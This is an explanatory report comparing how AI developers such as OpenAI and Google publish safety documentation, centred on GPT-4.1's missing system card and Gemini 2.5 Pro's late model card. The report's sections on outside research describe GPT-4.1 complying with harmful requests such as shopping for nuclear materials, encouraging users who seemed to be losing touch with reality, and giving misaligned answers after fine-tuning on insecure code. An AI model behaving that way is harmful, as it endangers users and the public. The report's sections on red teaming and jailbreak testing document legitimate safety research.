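# How leading AI developers document the safety of their models: a comparison from GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 onward

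## What AI developers publish about a model's safety

A company that releases a new artificial intelligence model usually publishes a document describing what the model is for, how the company tested it and what harm the tests suggest it could do. A model is the trained program, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, on which a product such as the chatbot ChatGPT runs. Developers most often call the document a model card or system card, and they follow no shared standard for its contents. Here, "safety report" means any document in which a developer reports safety tests of a named model.

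Frontier models, those at or near the most capable of their time, get the closest attention. Developers may run dangerous-capability evaluations on them, which test whether a model could seriously help with large-scale harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or carry it out itself. Developers and laws define "frontier" differently, which matters when a company argues that a release is not a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

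### From the model card to the system card

The model card came out of research on bias. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and others had shown that commercial face recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and these errors came to light only after the systems were in use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in January 2019) proposed that developers attach a one- to two-page record to every trained model they release. The template has nine sections, starting with the model's maker and intended use and ending with ethical considerations and caveats. Its core is a set of test results, which the developer breaks down by group and by combinations such as age and sex. One of the two sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows that the program is wrong much more often when it labels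 an older man as smiling than when it labels other people as smiling.

A template like this suits a program with one task, but a general-purpose language model has many uses. By the early 2020s, concern had also widened beyond unequal error rates to include the harm a model might help someone do. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of test results, criticizes the original template for lacking a dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments.

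Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) raised a different objection, that models seldom work alone. The same image classifier can flag harmful posts in one system and choose posts to show people in another, and a card about the classifier doesn't show this difference. Meta's first system card therefore described the whole process of ranking posts in the Instagram feed, in terms it hoped ordinary users could follow.

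OpenAI took up both ideas when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 System Card*, it credits model cards, Meta's system cards and its own earlier notes on the image generator DALL·E 2, and explains that the analysis often covers the whole system, meaning the model plus usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card keeps little of the 2018 template. It runs to thirty pages before its references and covers twelve areas of risk, including false statements, cybersecurity and the proliferation of weapons.

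The title of a developer's document, such as "system card", is a poor guide to its contents. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for their frontier models, while Google focused on model cards and Microsoft wrote "Transparency Notes" that served much the same purpose. Meta had 22 system cards, most of them about how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see.

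### What each kind of document covers

A **model card**, in the strict sense, is a short standard document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Google publishes them for its Gemini models, and thousands of smaller developers post them with models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Using the format does not guarantee that a card is complete. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) examined ten Hugging Face cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models popular at the time. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, and six gave some assessment of the risks of using the model. None, including the five praised cards, explained security measures against outside threats. The sample was small, and hardly any of the cards came from a frontier developer.

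A **system card** is longer than a model card and covers the model together with its safeguards and deployment. System cards have grown since GPT-4, for which OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the system card reports over 400 external testers and more than 5,000 hours of work, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), an anonymous blog post.

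The **technical report** comes from the tradition of the scientific paper and explains how a developer built a model and how well the model performs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains many pages of exam and benchmark scores, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers. OpenAI left out the model's size, computing power, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. The system card follows the appendix. A technical report can therefore be long and contain almost nothing about danger, or it can include the entire safety report as an annex.

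A **safety framework** is a developer's standing policy, not specific to any one model, on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Its central element is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. In September 2026, The AI Downside named two frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers need the framework to understand what the test results in a system card commit the company to.

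Developers publish a **periodic risk report** at regular intervals rather than with each model release. It reviews the risks from a developer's models as a group and can cover changes that happened after a model's release. Anthropic's September 2026 Threat Intelligence Report is a narrower example of periodic reporting, covering misuse that the company had detected and disrupted. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, highlight one of its cases, a domestic surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Testing before release could not have found that case, but the report does not replace an assessment of what the models can do.

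### How a safety report comes about

The GPT-4 card is old, but OpenAI described the work behind it in enough detail to show the usual order of steps.

For the first, internal tests, OpenAI staff wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm and other content its policies forbid. They then used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human reviewers to check how often the model produced such content. Much of this was automated, so staff could repeat the tests on successive versions of the model during training.

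The developer then brings in outsiders, often for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and chose people from fields ranging from nuclear risk to education. It conceded that the group leaned towards English-speaking Western countries and towards the kinds of risk that academics and AI firms already had in mind. One tester, the Alignment Research Center, ran preliminary tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI reported the conclusion that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so, but the Federation of American Scientists quotes the Center as calling the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons".

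The developer then adds safeguards and tests again, so a single report can describe more than one version of a model. OpenAI wrote about "GPT-4-early", which had minimal safeguards, and "GPT-4-launch", the version it released. Many of the alarming passages concern the early version, which is reasonable because it shows what the model can do when safeguards fail. But anyone comparing two developers has to check that the results come from comparable versions.

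The developer then compares the test results with capability thresholds. This step barely existed in 2023, when OpenAI recommended it to developers in the card: "above a safety critical threshold, assurance of sufficient safety is required." Under a safety framework, the developer sets the threshold in advance, judges whether the results reach it, and then decides whether to release the model and with which safeguards.

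Last, staff make choices when they edit a text for the public. OpenAI left image input and custom fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) out of the GPT-4 card's scope, although the technical report that precedes it presents GPT-4 as a model that accepts images. OpenAI disclosed these exclusions and said that it had "cherry picked" its examples to illustrate particular harms. It also said that taking part in the red teaming did not mean endorsing the release.

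The developer controls all of this, except for any part that a law now fixes. It chooses the tests and the outside testers, decides what access the testers get, writes the thresholds, and edits the published account. Mitchell and colleagues recognised this weakness when they proposed model cards. They wrote that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They wanted third-party audits as well.

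Developers have decent reasons for some of this control. Before release, nobody else has the model unless the developer shares it. Meta also warned in 2022 that too much detail could help people attack a system, and this concern is stronger for a test about biological weapons. But readers usually cannot tell whether a developer left something out for security or for convenience.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

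OpenAI was following custom when it published the GPT-4 card. A few months later, on 21 July 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments, which included publishing such documents. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists "transparency reports" among the things they agreed to publish. According to a more precise summary by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, the companies would publish reports "for all new significant model public releases", covering capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, and risks to society.

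The phrase doesn't specify which releases count as significant or how soon the report must follow. A separate commitment on testing, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is similarly limited, promising internal and external red teaming for "major public releases of new models within scope". Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the commitments explicitly target frontier models, so a company could honor them and still release less capable models without a report. The commitments were also unenforceable. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* quotes Paul Barrett of New York University, who called them "an important first step" and wanted Congress to follow with legislation.

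The second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from a summit in Seoul. The UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had signed, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Others joined later. The announcement's wording on public reporting is "public transparency on their approaches to frontier AI safety".

The White House promise applies to each significant release, whereas the Seoul promise, which refers to "approaches", applies mainly to the company's policy. According to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each signatory would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. The companies also agreed to be publicly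 transparent about how they carried this out. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in early 2025, whereas the 2023 wording set no deadline.

Together, the two texts give critics a fair basis for complaint when a signatory releases a clearly significant model and publishes nothing, but they give much weaker support to a complaint that a report came three weeks late or left out a particular test.

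### Who reads the reports

Mitchell and her co-authors expected the readers of model cards to include software developers, policymakers and people harmed by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. In July 2026 Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, academics and civil society groups, published draft guidance on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial and sustainability reports. An annex to its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) lists groups of readers and rates how widely each uses different documents. "Primary" means that the group uses the document widely, "relevant" means that it often uses the document but others are the main readers, and "limited" means that some of the group may use it.

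| Document | Investors | Civil society, labour | Regulators | Business customers, developers | Insurers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and system cards | Relevant | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |
| Company filings with financial regulators | Primary | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Primary | Limited |
| Voluntary reports on responsible AI | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Relevant | Limited | Relevant |
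| Incident reports | Limited | Limited | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |

Partnership on AI's ratings are a general analysis, not survey results, but they show that one document has to serve readers with different needs. Four of the six groups are primary readers of the cards. Business customers want to know where the model fails at the work they are buying it for. Safety researchers need a test's conditions in enough detail to judge or repeat it. Regulators look for evidence that a company has complied with a rule, and for facts on which to base the next one. Journalists, who are not in the table, mostly need dates and earlier promises, since the story is often that a company did not do what it had said it would.

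Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that no single report will satisfy everyone. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but will probably mean little to an investor or a policymaker. Both writers have an interest to declare, because Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it.

Partnership on AI's guidance concerns whole companies, but its central test also applies well to single models. The test, taken from accounting, is whether information is material, meaning that its omission could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decision. By that test, a missing evaluation for biological weapons matters greatly to a government but hardly at all to a firm that wants help with translation. Partnership on AI also warns that long disclosures can make material information hard to find, so page count is a bad measure of openness. It asks that formal reports be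 comparable and verifiable, and a document that the developer alone designs, fills in and edits is unlikely to be either.

The comparison between any two developers depends on four questions: whether a safety report exists for the release, whether it was published before or after people could use the model, what it contains, and who besides the developer can check it. The question of what a report contains became pressing in April 2025 with Meta's Llama 4.

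## Which releases get a safety report: OpenAI and GPT-4.1

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and that OpenAI would therefore publish no separate system card. Critics could not point to a clear rule the company had broken, because the voluntary promises companies made in 2023 and 2024 let each company decide which releases counted.

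### The launch

OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, only through its API, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, is long, and its performance claims are careful. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing reported problems in code repositories, compared with 33.2% for the older general-purpose model GPT-4o. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they would not run on its machines. It listed them and gave the lower score, 52.1%, that results from counting them as failures.

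The announcement makes similar claims for instruction following and for long inputs. GPT-4.1 could take in up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o models. Some of the announcement's figures are unflattering. GPT-4.1's score on Graphwalks, which tests reasoning across a long document, fell from 61.7% on inputs below 128,000 tokens to 19% on longer ones.

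On safety, by contrast, the post reports no refusal rates, no results from attempts to defeat the safeguards and no dangerous-capability evaluations. The closest it comes to discussing safety is a remark that early testers found GPT-4.1 more literal than its predecessors, with advice to write explicit prompts. Yet OpenAI promoted the models as considerably better at powering agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf and can do more damage than a chatbot that only writes text.

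Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model depends on which test is used. These are some of the scores OpenAI published at launch for GPT-4.1 and three earlier OpenAI models. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition for school students.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 | o1 (high) | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54.6% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
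| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 48.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |

OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than GPT-4.1 in science and mathematics. GPT-4.1 beat all of them in software, and OpenAI called it "a leading model for coding". A developer worried about biological weapons would look mainly at the science scores, and one worried about cyberattacks at the software scores, so calling the model "not frontier" involves an unstated choice about which danger to consider.

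OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. When it announced GPT-4.1, it said it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July, saying that GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities at a much lower price. Customers who replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 were then using a model that had no safety report.

### The objections

Critics could cite OpenAI's own record. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the company called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability, and in 2024 it welcomed the Seoul commitments. It had also used the term "frontier" loosely. Earlier in 2025, it released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, several weeks before publishing the safety report in which it described the product as a frontier model.

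The day after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, was broadly pleased to see an update but noticed that it no longer included a commitment to test versions of its models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Such tests are meant to find out the most a model can do when someone puts work into it, which is called elicitation. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary. He thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it, but he wanted OpenAI to be open about having dropped it.

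The new framework also removed persuasion, including the use of models to spread disinformation, from pre-release testing. OpenAI would address it through usage rules and by detecting influence campaigns. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune anonymously that the change seemed reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release. If the researcher is right, a system card for GPT-4.1 would have had little to report on that risk.

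OpenAI had compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o throughout its marketing, and Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the security firm SplxAI, told CyberScoop that he expected many businesses to switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. He thought OpenAI should have foreseen this and documented the new model accordingly.

### ChatGPT and the Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025, a month after releasing GPT-4.1 only through its API, OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-4.1 mini the default small model for all ChatGPT users, including those on the free plan. OpenAI had planned to keep GPT-4.1 in the API, but users wanted it in ChatGPT, according to Michelle Pokrass, a research lead at the company quoted by VentureBeat.

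OpenAI now defended its decision more fully, saying that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modality (a kind of input or output, such as sound or video) and did not surpass o3, the reasoning model it had released two days after GPT-4.1. The company had run safety tests on GPT-4.1 but had not written them up as a card. This argument is better than OpenAI's bare statement in April, because readers can check it by comparing GPT-4.1 with o3. They could not have done so when OpenAI made that statement, as o3 was not yet out.

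On the same day, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with safety scores for its main models under four headings: harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its rules), hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and the instruction hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's.

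VentureBeat and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) both reported GPT-4.1's scores, which all run from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals | Share of answers to harmful requests that stay within OpenAI's policies | 0.99 |
| Challenging refusals | The same, with harder prompts | 0.86 |
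| Human-sourced jailbreaks | Resistance to attacks that human red teamers wrote | 0.96 |
| StrongREJECT | Resistance to attacks from the research literature | 0.23 |
| System and user conflict | Obeying the system's instruction when the user contradicts it | 0.71 |
| SimpleQA | Correct answers to short factual questions | 0.40 |
| PersonQA | Correct answers to questions about people | 0.63 |

The two jailbreak scores seem to contradict each other because of how OpenAI calculates them. According to the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI's StrongREJECT score is goodness@0.1, which counts only the 10% of attack techniques that work best against the model for each harmful request. A score of 0.23 therefore means that an attacker who knows which techniques work will usually get through, not that 77% of all attacks succeed. GPT-4o mini and o3 both did better.

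VentureBeat was generous to read the 0.96 on human-written attacks as a sign of stronger safety in everyday use, because the prompts come from earlier red teaming and a model can resist old attacks while remaining open to new ones. OpenAI (2025) made the same point about its test of conflicts between system and user. Testers had found those prompts by working on particular models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word on other models, which could have weaknesses that these prompts don't expose.

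The hub's one real advantage over a system card was that OpenAI meant to update it, whereas a card describes a model at launch. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company's explanation of this difference. But a list of scores is a small part of a safety report, and OpenAI called the hub's contents "a subset" of its results in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. None of the hub's four headings covers biological, chemical or cyber capability, so it could not support the claim that mattered most to the exemption, that GPT-4.1 came nowhere near a capability threshold. Scores also don't show how hard the testers tried, whether anyone outside the company took part, which safeguards were switched on, or who weighed the results and decided to release the model.

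Regular updating also has the drawback of making the hub a poor archive. eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* (2025) reports OpenAI's reasoning that older testing methods become outdated as models improve, and its intention to replace tests on which every model does well. Replacing those tests is sensible, but someone who wants to know in 2027 what OpenAI knew about GPT-4.1 in April 2025 needs a dated document.

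### What outside researchers found

SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 soon after its release, reusing a financial-advice chatbot from its earlier work on GPT-4o. The chatbot's instructions included 11 security directives against abuses such as leaking data or producing harmful content. Over more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended phrasing for GPT-4.1 to the old instructions did not help and sometimes increased the errors. The team got better results only after spending four to five hours writing new instructions from scratch, which ran to almost 1,400 words.

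SplxAI sells this kind of testing, and one chatbot is a narrow base for a general claim. Still, the result fits OpenAI's own remark that GPT-4.1 takes instructions literally. Jurinčić told CyberScoop that a model can be excellent at a specific task and hard to protect, because somebody has to spell out everything it must not do. A card would probably have warned customers only in part. On launch day, it could have included the hub's score of 0.71 for conflicts between system and user messages, which points in the same direction. But customers needed to know that safety instructions written for GPT-4o would protect them less well on GPT-4.1, and a developer discovers that only by swapping one model for the other under the same instructions.

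A larger test followed in June and early July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results. Anthropic used a version of its own model, Claude, as an automated investigator. It played the user, invented the setting and pressed the model under test in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude then scored the conversations, in most cases blind to which model it was judging.

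GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with plainly harmful requests more readily than the researchers had expected, as long as the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model) encouraged it. They helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials on the dark web and plan attacks on sporting events, and a direct request was usually enough. In a less extreme case, GPT-4.1 drew up a portfolio for a retired 68-year-old widow who was worried about volatility. Prompted by a simulated adviser, it put 55% of her money into shares, including leveraged funds and cryptocurrency, and calculated that the firm's yearly fees would rise from about 1% to around 3%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were also the models most prone to encourage users who seemed to be losing touch with reality, often after suggesting that they seek help.

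These findings are limited in part because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. OpenAI had also relaxed some of the filters around its models for the exercise, so the results describe the models themselves and may not apply to ChatGPT. The researchers warned that the scores are meaningless as absolute values because they depend on the 250 scenarios the team chose, and they preferred to give broad impressions. They called none of the models egregiously misaligned, and Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults to a lesser degree.

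A card like the one for GPT-4.5 might have missed most of this. It would have shown the 0.99 on standard refusals, which looks excellent, and the 0.23 on StrongREJECT, which should have made a careful reader suspicious. It is unlikely to have shown what happens over 32 turns with a permissive system prompt. A card like Anthropic's might have, because the company had already used its automated investigator for the Claude 4 system card. OpenAI's omission deprived readers of an early warning about jailbreaks, and how much else they missed depends on how thorough the card would have been.

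GPT-4.1 can start giving harmful answers after a customer trains it further. In February 2025, two months before GPT-4.1 launched, researchers reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code changed its behaviour on subjects unrelated to programming. It sometimes answered harmless questions by declaring that AI should enslave humans or by giving violent advice. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found such answers about 20% of the time with GPT-4o and about 50% with GPT-4.1, but hardly ever with weaker models. GPT-4o never gave them without the extra training, and training on secure code had no similar effect.

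Others have since reproduced the result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the training on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alignment scores, based on 30 answers to each of eight questions, fell in all four models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that a model trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behaviour looked well behaved on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt mentioned coding.

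None of this shows that GPT-4.1 misbehaves as OpenAI supplies it, and almost no customers would train a model on insecure code. But OpenAI sells fine-tuning through its API, and both GPT studies in *Persona-Model Collapse* used that service, so the behaviour of fine-tuned models is part of the system that a system card is supposed to describe. OpenAI could have run the February experiment on GPT-4.1 before release. Its past practice gives little reason to think it would have published the result, since it left custom fine-tuning out of the GPT-4 card in 2023, and Adler's complaint concerned a promise about fine-tuned models. *Conditional misalignment* suggests that a developer could also have run the test and missed the problem.

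### Does risk follow capability?

OpenAI's exemption relies on the inference that if its most capable model tests below the threshold for help with biological weapons, a weaker model will almost certainly be below it too, so readers would learn nothing from a second report. For the worst dangers, this is a good argument. The exemption also spares people from writing and reading many near-identical reports.

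The inference covers what a model can do, but not which requests it will comply with. In Anthropic's tests, o3 was more capable than GPT-4.1 and also among the most cautious models, while GPT-4.1 often complied at the first request. Someone seeking help with a crime needs a model that is both capable enough and willing to help, and a report on o3 doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 is such a model.

Other harms depend on how many people use a model. A chatbot that flatters one user in ten thousand into a delusion does far more harm with hundreds of millions of users than with a thousand. By this measure GPT-4.1 mini deserved more attention than o3, because it became the default for people who never choose a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both treated GPT-4.1 as important because of how widely it was used. OpenAI listed it among the models powering ChatGPT at the time of the two companies' joint exercise,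 and Anthropic's Bowman and colleagues included it in a representative sample of the most widely used models.

A low price may have a similar effect. GPT-4.1 nano cost 10 cents per million input tokens, a twentieth of the price of GPT-4.1. That makes it attractive for sorting documents and, presumably, for bulk fraud or spam. This is an inference from a price list, which doesn't show how much such misuse took place.

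The evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. Emergent misalignment was worst in the more capable models, which supports OpenAI's view that capability is what to monitor, but it was also severe in a model that OpenAI had said was below the frontier. Exempting such models from a safety report is sound for catastrophic capabilities, as long as a stronger model has a published report and the weaker model's safeguards are at least as good. The exemption is not sound for jailbreaks, flattery of vulnerable users or changes through fine-tuning, because each model needs its own results for these.

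### The developers' rules for updates

When CyberScoop asked OpenAI for its policy, a spokesperson pointed to the new Preparedness Framework and a 2023 blog post. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. In the blog post, OpenAI prioritized safety testing only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

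Under the 2023 wording, a model has to outperform every model on the market, so a developer in second place could go for years without owing a report. The framework's wording is more demanding, since even a modest update can qualify if it might cross a threshold. But both standards cover when OpenAI must test or add safeguards, not when it must publish. If a model has no card, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI tested it and found nothing or decided in advance that testing was unnecessary.

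Anthropic had a more definite trigger. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in April 2025, it had to carry out a full new assessment of any model notably more capable than the last one it had assessed. A model counted as notably more capable after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar work. Google, in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, similarly aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, concentrates on the company's most advanced models and leaves more to the company's judgement.

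The clause about time is the most useful part of the Anthropic and Google rules. Small updates can add up to a large change even if none of them looks like a new frontier model, and the time clause requires testing anyway. Outsiders can also check a date, whereas only the developer knows the effective computing power. But these rules, too, cover only testing, and publication has depended on habit. Anthropic published more readily in 2025. That August, it released Claude Opus 4.1, a modest update to Claude Opus 4, with an addendum to the existing system card.

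An addendum would have addressed most of the criticism of GPT-4.1. In it, OpenAI could have named o3 as the reference model, published the jailbreak scores a month earlier than it did, and stated which dangerous-capability evaluations it had run or skipped, and why. OpenAI already had at least some of the results.

### OpenAI's practice since GPT-5

OpenAI has since documented many more of its smaller releases, although it still calls some of them updates and reports their safety results in shorter documents.

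| Release | Date | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, mini and nano | April 2025 | No card; hub scores for GPT-4.1 from May |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Full system card |
| New default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant | January 2026 | A release note |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | Its own system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 2026 | One card for all three |
| GPT-5.6 Sol update in ChatGPT | August 2026 | A separate safety document |
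| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Full system card and a safety overview |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Autumn 2026 | Addendum to the Astra card |
| GPT-6 Luna update | October 2026 | Addendum to the Luna card |

The GPT-5.6 card is the clearest break with the reasoning of April 2025. The family resembled GPT-4.1, mini and nano, with Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper model and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. For both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, OpenAI treated all three as High, a level that requires extra safeguards under its framework. By 2026 a developer could not safely assume that its budget model was below the thresholds, and exempting everything except the flagship would have left out two models that needed strong safeguards.

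OpenAI has also begun to test how its models behave in ordinary use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took typical anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used automatic labelling to estimate how often it misbehaved. In the document for the August update to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Testing this way accounts for the different risks that the most used and most capable configurations can carry. That update also included the first dedicated tests of how the model treats teenagers.

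The shorter documents vary in scope. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers disallowed content, images, simulated users in mental distress, jailbreaks, prompt injection (hidden commands in material the model reads) and health advice. A similar card would have suited GPT-4.1 mini, a fast model for a mass audience. An addendum is harder to use by itself. To judge GPT-6.1 Terra, a reader also needs the Astra card and has to work out which older results still apply. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi found even the full GPT-5.6 card a light read, without much of the material he was used to seeing in Anthropic's cards.

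By the end of October 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects these documents, listed cards or addenda for an image generator, a voice model, a specialised cyber model and even a classifier that detects images of child abuse. The absence of GPT-4.1 from such a list would have been conspicuous. By then, the model was no longer available in ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced that it would withdraw it from the chatbot on 13 February 2026, with no change in the API for the time being.

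The same release notes still have a gap. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to give it a more conversational default personality. The entry has a few sentences about tone, warmth and emoji, and no safety results. Because the model itself was not new, probably none of the developers' rules required a report. But Bowman and colleagues expected changes to Claude's system prompt to reduce the harm from flattery, so prompt changes could presumably also increase it.

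## When the safety report appears: Google, xAI and the Chinese developers

A safety report is most useful on the day a model comes out, when customers are deciding whether to adopt it and outside researchers can compare their first findings with the developer's. A few weeks later, businesses have built the model into their products and the developer is often working on the next version. Critics can still argue that the company should have held the model back, but by then the report only records a decision already made. A late report matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

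In 2025 Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each released a leading model without a safety report and published one later. The gap was 22 days for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 42 days for xAI's Grok 4. These numbers depend on when the count starts and which document ends it, and developers have a good deal of control over both.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published no safety report when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 in AI Studio, its site for programmers, and Gemini Advanced, its paid chatbot service. It advertised the model as its most capable yet and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The launch date comes from *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), a page by Promptfoo, a company that tests the security of AI models.

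On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a model card a week later. The spokesperson did not answer their question about whether the British or American government AI safety institutes had tested the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

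If the spokesperson was right, Google was late only in publishing its results. That is a smaller fault than releasing an untested model, but for three weeks nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had tested the model before releasing it.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, labelled "experimental" | 0 |
| 16 April | First model card, without dangerous-capability results | 22 |
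| 9 May | Updated card, with dangerous-capability results | 45 |
| 27 June | Card for the generally available model, referring readers to a technical report | 94 |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven numbered pages, though Fortune counted six, perhaps because the last holds little more than a short list. Google devoted a full page to benchmark scores against rival models. It reported safety results on five automated measures, each only as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's content policies in text answers fell by 3.6 percentage points. Without the older model's rate, readers cannot work out how often the new model violates those policies.

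In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google said it had run tests under its safety framework, but it gave no results from them and promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities soon. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that one AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

By 9 May Google had added the missing results to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). In its framework, Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold well below each one as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it did reach the alert threshold for the first level of help with cyberattacks. Google wrote that models might reach the level itself "in the foreseeable future". In autonomous hacking challenges, the model had solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of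 13 medium ones and one of 13 hard ones. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards.

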